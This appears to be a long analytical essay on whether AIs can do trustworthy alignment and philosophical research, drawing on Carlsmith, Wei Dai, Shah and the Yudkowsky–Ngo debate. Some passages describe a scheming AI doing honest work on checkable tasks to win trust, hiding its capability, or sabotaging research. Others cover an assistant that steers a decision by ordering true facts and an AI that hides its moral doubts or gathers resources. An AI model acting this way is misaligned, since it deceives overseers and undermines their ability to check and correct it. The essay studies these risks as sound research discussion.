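People are really supervising the research only if they can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith first considers AIs that aren't scheming, because even these can go wrong. They might flatter the biases of the people assessing them, exploit flaws in the scoring, or produce work that the assessors don't know how to judge. A reader of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly objected that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers will also reward the wrong strategies.

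Reviewers can look at the research itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or at how it was produced, which he calls process-focused evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, someone can try to follow its claims, or find out whether its writers are respected physicists and whether other physicists reviewed it. People usually do some of both. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this assumes the suspect couldn't have invented such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

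Human experts can judge some alignment research directly, as they judge each other's, and AIs can help them through scalable oversight. For example, two AIs might argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge, or a team might break a large question into smaller ones. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can make up for every gap in understanding. He doesn't expect a crowd of ordinary online workers to be able to assess new string theory research, however many debates they hear. But an MVP only has to match top human researchers, so experts would be assessing work closer to a colleague's.

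It may be hard to tell whether an AI's alignment work is as good as a top expert's, because the experts disagree about whose work is good. This is a serious problem for the plan. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people spent ten years failing to settle whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, was right. An AI's work could be even harder to judge, since the AI might not be honest, as both of those researchers were.

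Process-focused evaluation can help where nobody can judge the results well. Evaluators need to predict how an AI will behave when it moves from work people can check to work they can't. Suppose reviewers can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1, see whether it does well on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. They could also train an AI to imitate a trusted researcher and test how closely it matches that person's work on new problems. Or they could examine the AI's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. Reading a model's written reasoning is another check, but it has become less dependable, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model.

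A scheming AI could spoil much of this evidence. It could do honest work at levels 1 and 2 so that people would trust it at level 3, or it could hide how capable it was. Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first AIs able to do top-level research may not be schemers, people may be able to detect and prevent scheming, or they may be able to get useful work even from schemers. He finds the third option frightening and would use it only temporarily, because people would have to catch deliberate sabotage mainly by examining the work itself. Sabotage is easier to catch this way in a claim that people can test by experiment than in a philosophical argument.

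### How experiments could make conceptual research trustworthy

Carlsmith's plan depends on using experiments to improve both kinds of evaluation. If AIs could do empirical alignment research as well as top experts, people could run a very large number of these experiments, including ones that no human would have thought of.

Researchers can test a debate method on questions whose answers they already know. One AI argues for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and a judge who doesn't know which is right decides between them. If judges usually choose the right answer, the method has passed one test. A harder test would use recent results in string theory that the AI hasn't seen in training. Physicists from other fields would try to reproduce the results with the AI's help, and the researchers would compare the physicists' conclusions with the published ones.

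Such tests are harder to design for conceptual questions, but Carlsmith has several suggestions. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people do better. They could test forecasting by asking an AI about events that happened after its training data ends. They could build a simple simulated society, ask AIs to predict what will happen in it or what a new policy would do, and run the simulation to check. In academic philosophy, experts agree more about whether an argument is original or an objection is strong than about the big questions, so researchers could use those narrower judgements as a standard.

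Automation would also help with the process checks. AIs could observe a model in a huge variety of situations, look for patterns in its behaviour and test whether those patterns predict what it does next. Human psychologists can't test their subjects this extensively. AIs could also do far more of the slow work of tracing which parts of a network produce a given behaviour.

These experiments would produce clear scores, but people would still have to decide how far the scores apply elsewhere. Someone who catches mistakes that a researcher planted may miss the ones that philosophers make naturally, just as a probe trained on lies a model was instructed to tell may miss spontaneous ones. And moving from physics to ethics is a bigger change than moving from easy physics to hard physics. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog list scalable oversight itself among the hard-to-supervise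 tasks, so this stage of the plan may be harder to check than Carlsmith hopes. It helps his case that companies have commercial reasons to improve evaluation anyway, because they want to automate biology, business strategy and other work that is hard to score. But they may do so too late, or settle for a standard too low to prevent a catastrophe.

### Is the plan circular?

An alignment MVP is supposed to do conceptual research. If building one takes more conceptual research than people can do themselves, they need an MVP's help before they have one. Carlsmith acknowledges that this would be circular, and that any help would have to come from some other kind of AI. But he argues that building an AI that can do conceptual research needn't take a lot of conceptual research, just as building an AI that could automate physics wouldn't necessarily take a lot of physics.

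The comparison is enough to answer the charge that the plan is incoherent. Doing something and building a machine that does it are different skills, and developers have already trained models to discuss philosophy without first making much progress in philosophy themselves. The comparison is weaker evidence that the plan will work. Developers who train an AI in physics can use many settled results to teach and test it. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few agreed examples of excellent conceptual work, so developers have much less material to teach and test an AI with.

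This circularity can therefore be avoided only if humans can do the conceptual work needed for an MVP, perhaps with modest help from weaker AIs. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they can. He thinks people mostly need to do much more of the empirical research they are already doing, although he accepts that some major conceptual advance might be necessary.

Carlsmith concedes that people need a safety case for an MVP before they rely on it, and that developing one is partly a conceptual project. Somebody has to combine results from behavioural tests, studies of the model's internals and other sources into an accurate judgement of the risk, and no further experiment can safely settle whether that judgement is right. He is therefore relying on people to manage Recombine, one of the five conditions, without an MVP's help.

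He points out that engineers also make safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, which few people would call philosophy. The safety case for an MVP might also be simpler than it sounds, because people may not need to establish that its motives are good if the computer system it runs on gives it no way to do serious harm. But an AI whose research guides the design of later systems could do harm through that research, so a secure computer wouldn't be enough unless people could also spot errors in what the AI told them.

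### Philosophy as extending concepts

In his essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith argues that AIs will need philosophy to behave well, as well as to do philosophical research on request. Part of philosophy is working out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers might propose, for example, that knowledge is justified true belief, and then consider someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. That person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Philosophers can then change the definition or decide that the first reaction was mistaken. They keep revising their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

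People ordinarily use a word such as "honest" for a limited range of cases, and an AI that encounters cases well outside that range has to extend the word to them somehow. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when a model receives inputs unlike its training data.

Several ways of extending the same values may be reasonable, with none objectively correct. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Two people with similar starting values might develop them differently and reach opposite answers. People may still care a great deal about having the question settled by their own way of reasoning, even if they couldn't fully describe it. This is why Carlsmith speaks of "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind humans would endorse after reflection. Teaching it may be less like teaching mathematics and more like bringing someone up in a culture.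 Humans don't all reason alike, so someone still has to decide whose way of reasoning an AI should follow.

An AI doesn't need to have exactly the same concepts as humans, or extend them to new cases in exactly the same way. A close match matters more when a case is hard to classify and a wrong answer could do permanent damage.

### Manipulation

Manipulation has both features. Suppose an AI research assistant has to report mixed safety results to the person who decides whether to train a larger model. Every sentence will be true whatever the order, but the assistant can predict that she will approve the project if the report begins with the tests the current model passed, and reject it if the report begins with the tests the model failed.

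Human advisers often make choices like this, but they rarely know exactly what effect each version will have. The AI does know, so by choosing the order it effectively chooses her decision. A rule against lying doesn't help. Picking the order at random would stop the AI from steering her, but would leave an important decision to chance. The AI could warn her that the order was likely to influence her, but it could also predict the effect of each way of wording the warning. To do the right thing, it needs a good understanding of the difference between helping someone decide and deciding for them.

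Nobody has a satisfactory account of the difference between good advice and brainwashing. According to the essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, one reason is that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence. Both advice and brainwashing can change what a person wants, so an AI can't tell them apart simply by checking whether the person got what she wanted before the conversation began.

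The AI also can't always ask a human. Its wording would affect the answer, and there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for a human to follow. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence that deals with people through a million bots that exchange data in some elaborate form, and that has to decide whether the whole arrangement is manipulative.

Superintelligence would pose the extreme version of this problem, but Carlsmith expects the problem to arise earlier. He thinks most of the advanced AIs that people use for alignment research will probably be able to manipulate them. This threatens the staged plan because an AI could manipulate the people who check its work. If it even unintentionally leads them to accept weak research, their approval is little evidence that the research is sound.

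Developers could reduce the danger by limiting the AI's contact with people, for example by having it send written reports in a fixed format to reviewers it knows nothing about. That would leave it fewer ways to influence any particular person, but would also make it less useful as a colleague. The AI would still have to decide which findings to include and how to explain them. An imperfect concept of manipulation might be good enough at this stage, especially if the AI isn't trying to influence anyone, but nobody has shown how good the concept has to be.

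### Ability, willingness and the order of work

An AI that handles such cases well needs both the capability to do human-like philosophy and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects the capability to come eventually with general progress. A superintelligence would know better than any human how humans would extend their idea of manipulation to a new case, but it might not care. So he regards disposition as the main problem. Capability still matters in the short term because people want help from systems much weaker than superintelligence, which may not acquire the skill early enough without special effort.

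A philosophy exam would mostly test capability. A model could write an excellent essay on why the research assistant's choice of order is troubling, then write a real report in whichever order got its project approved. Reflection can also change what an AI is disposed to do. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that other things matter more, and begins to deceive people.

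He thinks getting AIs to do human-like philosophy is largely a special case of getting good conceptual research out of them, but that it could be harder. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, and engineers can test their methods of arguing for safety on systems that can't do much damage. Ethics has no such check, and even wide agreement among philosophers wouldn't show that they were right. If good ethical reasoning depends on peculiarities of human psychology, an AI is also less likely to pick it up from training in other subjects.

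Carlsmith would use much the same methods here as for other conceptual research. He would train AIs on good examples of philosophical reasoning, preferably ones in which someone applies a principle to a new situation on the spot, since academic papers contain mostly theoretical argument. He also suggests letting AIs reflect on their own principles, and perhaps modify themselves, inside a secure test environment so researchers can see where this leads.

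He proposes first building AIs that don't go rogue and using them for tasks that don't require a very human-like outlook. These tasks include empirical alignment research and, as he admits is more controversial, much conceptual research, such as making safety cases for new systems. He reasons that whether a system will kill people has an objective answer, so even alien species might arrive at similar ways of reasoning about it. These AIs could then help people with questions that need closer agreement with human judgement, perhaps by helping to build AIs with more human-like motives, by helping to create digital copies of human minds, or by finding ways for ordinary human deliberation to settle the questions. Until then, people would try to postpone decisions such as how to govern the settlement of space, where an early mistake could become permanent.

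Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophy and AI, thinks this understates the difficulties. Carlsmith himself recognizes that the problem of manipulation doesn't fit the order, because people can't put it off until they have AIs to help. If avoiding manipulation requires AIs to have a very human-like concept of it and to extend that concept in a very human-like way, the first-stage AIs will already need some of the philosophical ability that the plan leaves for later.

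## The case that philosophical competence cannot wait

Carlsmith treats manipulation as an awkward exception to an otherwise sensible order of work. Wei Dai thinks much of philosophy is also an exception. He thinks AIs strong in science but weak in philosophy could do permanent damage before anyone fixed the weakness, and that people might not notice the weakness because they understand so little about what makes philosophy good.

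### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-run future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. At first he could think of only three ways for AI to turn out well in this respect, and other people later suggested two more:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems first and program the answers into the AI.
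2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI, which then solves the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulations of humans.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after advanced AI exists but before anyone settles space. Humans then spend thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AIs.
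5. AIs are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure their share of the universe until they find the answers.

Dai says that competition, the difficulty of coordinating and what he calls "human safety problems" (the ways people's own values and judgement can fail) make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong. He doesn't assess the routes separately, but these obstacles affect them differently. Solving everything first takes time that competing companies are unlikely to allow. The second route replaces many hard questions with one that is also unanswered. An AI that learns from humans may learn their mistakes. A long pause requires the whole world to agree to it and keep agreeing. Dai thinks people would probably need at least a hundred years, and he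 sees little strategic difference between that and a million. The last route works only if users keep their judgement while living among very persuasive AIs, and if nobody's philosophical ignorance causes a disaster before the answers arrive.

Listing five routes doesn't rule out a sixth. A reader who works in physics commented that such arguments often reflect a lack of imagination. Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because it seemed to contain an unavoidable mathematical flaw. Other physicists found a way to calculate with it anyway, and it became the most precise theory in physics, though the reader says it is still mathematically inconsistent. Alignment researchers might likewise make adequate progress without settling the philosophy. Dai answered that he had listed only the routes people had thought of so far. He said that if people look for a long time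 and every plausible approach seems hard, that is useful evidence that the problem is hard. The reader agreed, and pointed out that physicists still have no quantum theory of gravity after decades of trying.

Another reader asked how good the future had to be, since people might need little philosophy for a pretty good future but a great deal for the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but didn't think anyone trying to reduce existential risk should count on it.

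The 2019 argument is about achieving a good future, which is a much broader aim than keeping AIs under control. An AI that followed instructions and never resisted shutdown would be aligned even if its users later made a terrible philosophical mistake. Carlsmith similarly replies that people need to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the full path or where it leads, and that they have always been in this situation.

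Dai therefore needs to show that the next few steps already require philosophy, and he has two main reasons for thinking they do. First, he thinks AI-assisted safety research needs philosophically competent AIs, a need he includes in his November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Second, he thinks AIs may damage people's values long before anyone reaches the distant questions. Either reason would bring his argument within the narrower aim of alignment, because people can lose control if they rely on bad safety research or if their AIs talk them out of caution.

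### Why the method of philosophy matters

Metaphilosophy studies what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Dai thinks people understand the method of science much better than the method of philosophy. Scientists can explain why a successful prediction supports a theory and why repeating an experiment gives better evidence than running it once. Philosophers seem to make progress too, but nobody has a comparable account of how they do it.

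Most people are reluctant to call the stopped-clock belief knowledge, for example, which might be evidence about knowledge itself or only about how English speakers use the word. With a good theory of philosophical method, we would know how much weight to give that reluctance. Without one, someone training an AI to do philosophy has to reward whichever answers seem right, with no independent way to check whether they are.

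Reflective equilibrium is the closest thing philosophy has to a standard method, but philosophers disagree about it too. A reader of Carlsmith's essay warned against making it part of the definition of the philosophy that AIs should do, and cited critics going back to Peter Singer in 1974.

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, also from 2019, uses terms from computer science to compare philosophy with mathematics. A problem belongs to the class called NP if a correct solution can be checked quickly, however hard it was to find. Mathematics is similar because a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. But in philosophy, people keep producing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, any of which can change how the earlier ones look. Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds of debate may be enough to settle every philosophical problem.

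This would limit the use of debate for scalable oversight. Suppose two AIs argue for ten rounds about whether some way of persuading people is manipulative, and a human judge then picks a winner. The judge can't tell whether an eleventh round would have introduced a distinction that reversed the result. The same can happen in a debate about physics, but an experiment may eventually reveal the error.

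Other accounts of philosophy are more encouraging. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards it as a science, though one closer to mathematics than to biology. If he is right, training that makes AIs better at science might make them better at philosophy too. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think the proper job of philosophy is to clarify language, which language models already do well. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may be ordinary clear reasoning, combined with logic, attention to evidence and a preference for simple explanations.

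These accounts give some reason to doubt that philosophy is a special case, but choosing between them is itself a problem in metaphilosophy. There may also be no correct method, which would give people even more reason to work on the question themselves, because an AI could become extremely intelligent without ever discovering which way of reasoning they wanted it to use. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He thinks this could take at least several decades, judging by the progress of related fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

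### Asking obedient AIs for help later

People may not have to solve metaphilosophy by themselves. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Dai's 2019 post that he was most optimistic about the fifth route. If developers can build corrigible AIs and enough of the people overseeing them care about philosophy, those people can work on the hard questions later with the AIs' help.

Dai replied that corrigible AIs could still corrupt people's values, either because somebody used them to do so or by accident. It could happen by accident if, for example, a man asked his assistant every evening for the best arguments for a political view he found interesting, and after a year held opinions he would once have found appalling. The assistant would have done everything he asked, and neither of them could tell whether he had learned something or simply given in to repetition.

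Shah thought deliberate corruption of values was mainly an incentive problem, to be handled through policy. To prevent accidental corruption, careful overseers could warn the AI about the danger, and a corrigible AI would then try to avoid it. If the AI needed to ask a question that might change the overseer's values, it could wait until it and the overseer had worked out a theory of how values become corrupted.

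Dai doubted people would be so careful. Companies compete to sell AIs that do what their customers want, so the customers would need to be cautious too. If the AIs obeyed overseers inside the companies instead, those overseers would have tremendous power, which could corrupt them in a different way. In a fast-moving world, an AI might also be unsure about many things at once and have no safe way to ask about them. Shah agreed that the overseers' power was a problem. He hoped governments could keep ordinary users from seriously harming anyone but themselves.

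Shah and Dai then reached what Shah called a crux. Shah asked why an overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't solve metaphilosophy together. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem too, so if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. Shah saw no reason why an AI's ability to help should depend on whether humans had already started, and he added that if the problem was too hard for AIs, that would be true whatever people did now.

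Shah's point weakens the claim that nobody can delegate metaphilosophy, but it doesn't remove the risk of waiting. Dai has also suggested a hybrid design, where an AI works out what idealised versions of its users would conclude and uses this to undo any corruption later, but he points out that damage done before developers switch to such a design would probably be permanent. Shah remained optimistic, but he eventually cut that view from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

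Readers made the same reply in 2025, in the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, another of Dai's posts. One argued that most philosophical problems could wait until after people had built a general AI, as long as it was corrigible. But the same reader noted that even if philosophers found the right answers and put them into the AI, the public might demand that somebody "correct" them into wrong ones. Corrigibility lets people postpone philosophy, but the outcome then depends on the judgement of whoever can make the corrections.

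### Why science might pull ahead

Dai expects AI to speed up technology more than philosophy. If it sped up philosophy as much as everything else, people would at least be no worse off than before. Shah pointed out in their 2019 exchange that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Dai has to show that AI will make the gap grow faster than it would have otherwise.

Dai's main reason is that technology has a ground truth. Engineers find out whether a bridge stands, and even a few such results can keep a line of research from going badly wrong. Developers can therefore train AIs very hard on technical problems. If they trained AIs equally hard to produce philosophy that people approve of, the AIs might simply become better at winning approval. He also expects companies to spend more on technical ability because customers will pay more for it.

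Shah replied that scientific data can be scarce too, because experiments take time, while much philosophy is freely available on the internet. He expected developers to produce AIs by a process somewhat like the one that produced humans, so the AIs would have a similar mix of abilities. He also said that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there might be more room for improvement in philosophy than in technology. Shah described these intuitions as fragile.

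Dai accepted that AIs might acquire philosophical ability the way humans did, but he thought it was risky to rely on this because nobody understands how humans acquired it. And if an AI did seem to be helping with philosophy, people wouldn't know whether it was leading them astray. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument. Seven years later, there is some evidence for each of their views. Companies have trained models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, as Dai's argument about incentives would predict, but Carlsmith finds those models decent at philosophy.

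In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai warns that an AI could be brilliant at most things and strangely bad at philosophy, just as image generators once made impressive pictures of people with four or six fingers on a hand. Later image generators draw hands much better, but developers had obvious and embarrassing mistakes to fix, since anyone can count fingers. A subtle mistake about what people owe to digital minds might go unnoticed for centuries.

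Among the optimists, Forethought points out that philosophy doesn't require physical experiments, so AIs could work on it quickly. Humans know some philosophy, and an AI could presumably imitate whatever allows them to know it. A very capable AI might also find a way to become good at philosophy. For instance, developers could look for styles of reasoning that work in subjects where answers can be checked, then have AIs apply them in subjects where answers can't. Forethought concedes that the right way to reason may differ between the two. A reader who found this objection persuasive quoted Forethought's answer that the proposal still gets people about as close to the right answers as they can get. That may be true, but the best available method could still be a poor one.

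In a January 2026 comment on Carlsmith's essay about human-like philosophy, Dai doubts that humans can provide enough good feedback through examples and marking, because both are slow, expensive and not completely trustworthy. He adds that human marking becomes unsafe when a superhuman AI is trying to get high marks. He finds the public results from scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expects it to have special trouble with philosophy. He also thinks an AI might seem philosophically competent while lacking some important part of how humans do philosophy.

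Dai's last criticism is that human philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, even within a single tradition, and the world contains many traditions. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow have AIs reproduce the whole range, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith had compared the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to that of whom it should be aligned to, and chose not to settle it. But it is an immediate practical question for a company deciding what to train on.

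Dai also considers AIs that surpass humans in most areas but still lag in philosophy. He thinks it would be too late to stop by then, since such AIs could already be building their own successors. One reply is that people don't usually give power to anyone they know to be incompetent. Nobody would employ AIs as mathematicians if they were bad at mathematics, for example. That reply is reassuring about jobs that people recognise as philosophical. But an AI that runs a company or plans safety research will face questions about fairness, honesty and acceptable risk in its ordinary work, and its employer may have hired it for its engineering ability.

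### Obedience and philosophical doubt

Alignment training itself might cause some of the lag. Dai has argued that making an AI more obedient could make it worse at philosophy. Philosophers haven't agreed on what values are or whether moral claims can be objectively true, so he thinks a competent alignment researcher, human or AI, should be uncertain about both. But several of the possible answers conflict with complete obedience to humans. If morality is objective, perhaps an AI should follow it even when people want something else. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, the AI's values might differ from any human's.

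An AI that took these possibilities seriously couldn't be certain it ought to obey. Dai thinks a wise human in that position would gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes and wait until somebody had solved moral philosophy. An AI might reasonably decide to do the same. Developers would want to train it not to, since gathering resources for its own future purposes is close to what Carlsmith calls going rogue.

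The training could convince the AI that there is no objective morality, because that belief interferes least with obedience. The AI might instead say it is uncertain about morality in general but never apply that doubt to itself, which would distort its reasoning about AI values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Corrigibility creates a similar tension, because a corrigible AI has to accept correction from people who may be wrong about something important.

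All this assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its behaviour. A reader questioned whether that had to be true of every system. Developers might build one system that researches philosophy without any sense of itself as an agent, another that uses the results to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and a third that follows instructions and has no philosophical ambitions. This is close to Drexler's idea of separate services, and it would give defenders of the engineering view a way to keep philosophical ability separate from power. The reader wasn't sure this would remove the conflict, because the planning system would still have to understand the philosophy well enough to use it, and might then apply it to its own position.

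An AI that doubts its own moral judgement also has a reason to let people check it rather than act independently, much as a new doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis asks a colleague. Dai's conclusion is most convincing for an AI that has good grounds to think its judgement is better than its overseers'. To test the weaker claim that obedience training damages reasoning, developers could give a model the same philosophical problems before and after the training, including problems about whether AIs should obey.

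Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, Dai's main hope had been for AIs that were both aligned and very good at philosophy. The argument has led him to think that combination is less likely. A defender of the engineering view could take this as a reason to keep philosophical ability out of AI systems, but humans would then have to do the philosophy, and Dai doesn't think they can finish it in time without a long pause in AI development.

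### Problems that decision-makers don't see

Companies might slow down voluntarily if they knew that something important was missing. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow an AI into use until it is solved. One example is a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons. When a problem is illegible, meaning obscure or hard to understand, there is a high risk that leaders will go ahead without a solution because they don't know they need one. Dai thinks the philosophical competence of AIs is still largely illegible.

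Dai concludes from this that useful safety research could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a company is delaying a release until it solves the ten problems it can see, and there are two more it can't see. Solving each visible problem brings the release closer and leaves less time to discover the other two. Dai thinks it is best to make the hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. The idea came to him while he was trying to understand why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, although he had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment.

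Several readers doubted that leaders wait to solve even the problems they can see. One pointed out that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument applies to whichever problems do delay a release. That covers less research than he first suggested, since work on a problem that wouldn't have delayed anything can't bring the release forward. Another reader argued that if Carlsmith didn't work on Anthropic's specification for how its models should behave, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse specification.

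Dai mentions an objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve an easily visible problem first to learn how to solve a more obscure one. This fits Carlsmith's plan, in which experiments on current models help people evaluate conceptual research later. If that works, solving visible problems also reduces the risk from obscure ones. The question is then how much it helps compared with how much time it takes, and nobody has measured either.

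Dai has considered asking future AIs to explain the obscure problems to decision-makers. But he notes in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* that many of these problems are philosophical, so an adviser would need to be good at philosophy to recognise them. An AI that was bad at philosophy might give a company excellent advice about other dangers but miss these.

### Evidence of a lag

There is clear evidence for the scientific side of the predicted gap. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had written its solutions to Olympiad problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People must still confirm that the formal statement matches what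 the mathematicians meant, but mathematicians have a clear way to find mistakes, which Dai thinks philosophy lacks.

AI's success in mathematics shows a lag in philosophy only if its philosophical ability has improved less. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it reported much stronger results in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-form writing. This fits the predicted lag, but o1 is now an old model, and the comparison was with writing, not philosophy.

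Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) came closer in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Carlsmith thinks decision theory is one of the subjects where a wrong approach could be catastrophic, because decision theory affects how AIs behave in conflicts and negotiations. In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor fills two boxes, and then a person chooses to take both or only the second. The first box always holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

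If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a person who takes only the second box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A person who takes both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the second box, since that choice is good evidence that the box contains the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. Two copies of an AI face a similar situation when each must decide whether to cooperate, knowing that the other reasons the same way.

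Some questions in the dataset have undisputed answers, such as what a particular theory recommends in a particular case, while others ask what an agent should do where decision theorists disagree. The researchers found that models differed considerably in their opinions, and that the models best at the undisputed questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. Anyone can mark the answers to the undisputed questions, which test ability, but the tendency to favour evidential decision theory is much harder to interpret. Better reasoning may lead to that view, or more capable models may have picked it up from their training. Nobody can tell whether holding it makes the models better philosophers without first deciding which theory is right.

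*MoReBench*, a more recent test of practical ethics, includes 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid, such as noticing a relevant consideration or weighing a trade-off. Chiu and colleagues (2025) found that neither scores on mathematics, coding and science tests nor the usual relationship between model size and performance predicted how well a model would do. This is some evidence against the hope that philosophical competence arrives automatically with scientific ability. It isn't direct evidence of a growing gap, which would require comparing successive models in both areas.

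Tests like these also reward what experts already expect to see. A model could score well by mentioning every familiar consideration without judging which ones matter, and it might lose marks for a good new argument. This problem grows as AIs improve. In a podcast discussion, Forethought asked whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, because it is hard to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level. A written test also can't show whether a model will reason as carefully when it has work to finish and nobody has told it that the question is philosophical.

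Rising scores could even increase the danger. Few people currently trust AIs to settle philosophical questions, but more might if scores improved faster than real ability. In a second comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai suggested that AIs that lagged in philosophy might help avoid the danger by recognising this weakness, understanding what it implied and supporting a pause. He expects them to lack this strategic competence by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence. It may also be easier to test, since people can at least compare a model's confidence with its record on philosophical arguments that contain a known mistake.

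## The case that useful alignment research requires dangerous general ability

Dai worries about AIs that are brilliant at science and bad at philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks brilliance at science would be enough to get everyone killed. He argued about this with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in long online chats in September 2021, which Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo thought an AI could become good enough at research to solve alignment before it was able to take over the world, and Yudkowsky found this implausible. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to call any of his replies his main argument, because he had chosen them to answer Ngo's questions.

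### How much the research has to achieve

In Yudkowsky's best case, only a few developers will have artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people will have code that would destroy the world if somebody ran it on enough computing power. He therefore thinks the first developers must use their AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents this. His usual example is building microscopic machines that melt all the specialised chips AI runs on. He doesn't propose doing this, but he thinks a real pivotal act would need an AI about as powerful.

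Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which the AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than designing the tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He expects any alignment method that works in practice to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need, but alignment research is full of such topics.

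Ngo also wondered whether solving intellectual problems was safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, so an AI that only writes plans is little safer if people carry them out without understanding them. When Rohin Shah later summarised the debate, Yudkowsky told him that asking for a system weak enough to be safe but strong enough to save the world was like asking for "nonwet water". He thinks optimists avoid noticing this contradiction by staying vague about what their AI would do. They imagine it supplying complete recipes for molecular factories when asked how powerful it is, but only giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

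That is a fair challenge to anyone who promises both, but its force depends on how much a single system has to do. Shah thought that modest precautions, such as having an AI state plans without executing them, would let an AI be more intelligent before it became deadly. He saw a decent chance that this would be enough to get people to a pivotal act. And if alignment improves through many small results over several years, as Leike hopes, no single result has to be powerful enough to save the world.

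### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky's view of research rests on a distinction between shallow and deep patterns of problem-solving. A *shallow* pattern is something like a memorised answer or a rule of thumb, which works on problems similar to ones the system has already seen. A *deep* pattern is a general method that keeps working when the problem changes. A system with only shallow patterns might know what 27 times 18 is but be unable to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. When Yudkowsky gave this example, he admitted that OpenAI's programming model Codex had already shown the two abilities to be close together. He described GPT-3, a language model of the time, as a huge collection of shallow patterns.

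The deep pattern that worries him is a kind of search. The system considers a possible action *x*, predicts its result R(*x*), scores that result as S(R(*x*)), and looks for an action with a high score. A scientist and a con artist know different things but search in the same way. The scientist planning an experiment considers various set-ups, predicts what each would show, and picks one that would tell two hypotheses apart. The con artist considers various stories, predicts how the victim would react to each, and picks one that would get the money.

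Yudkowsky compares this to driving. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but lacks the ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Developers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He thinks the same is true of science and taking over the world, and that people underestimate the overlap because they don't know what the two tasks share. As evidence, he points out that humans have a part of the brain for vision but no part for designing cars. They design cars with abilities that their ancestors used to chip handaxes and deal with one another.

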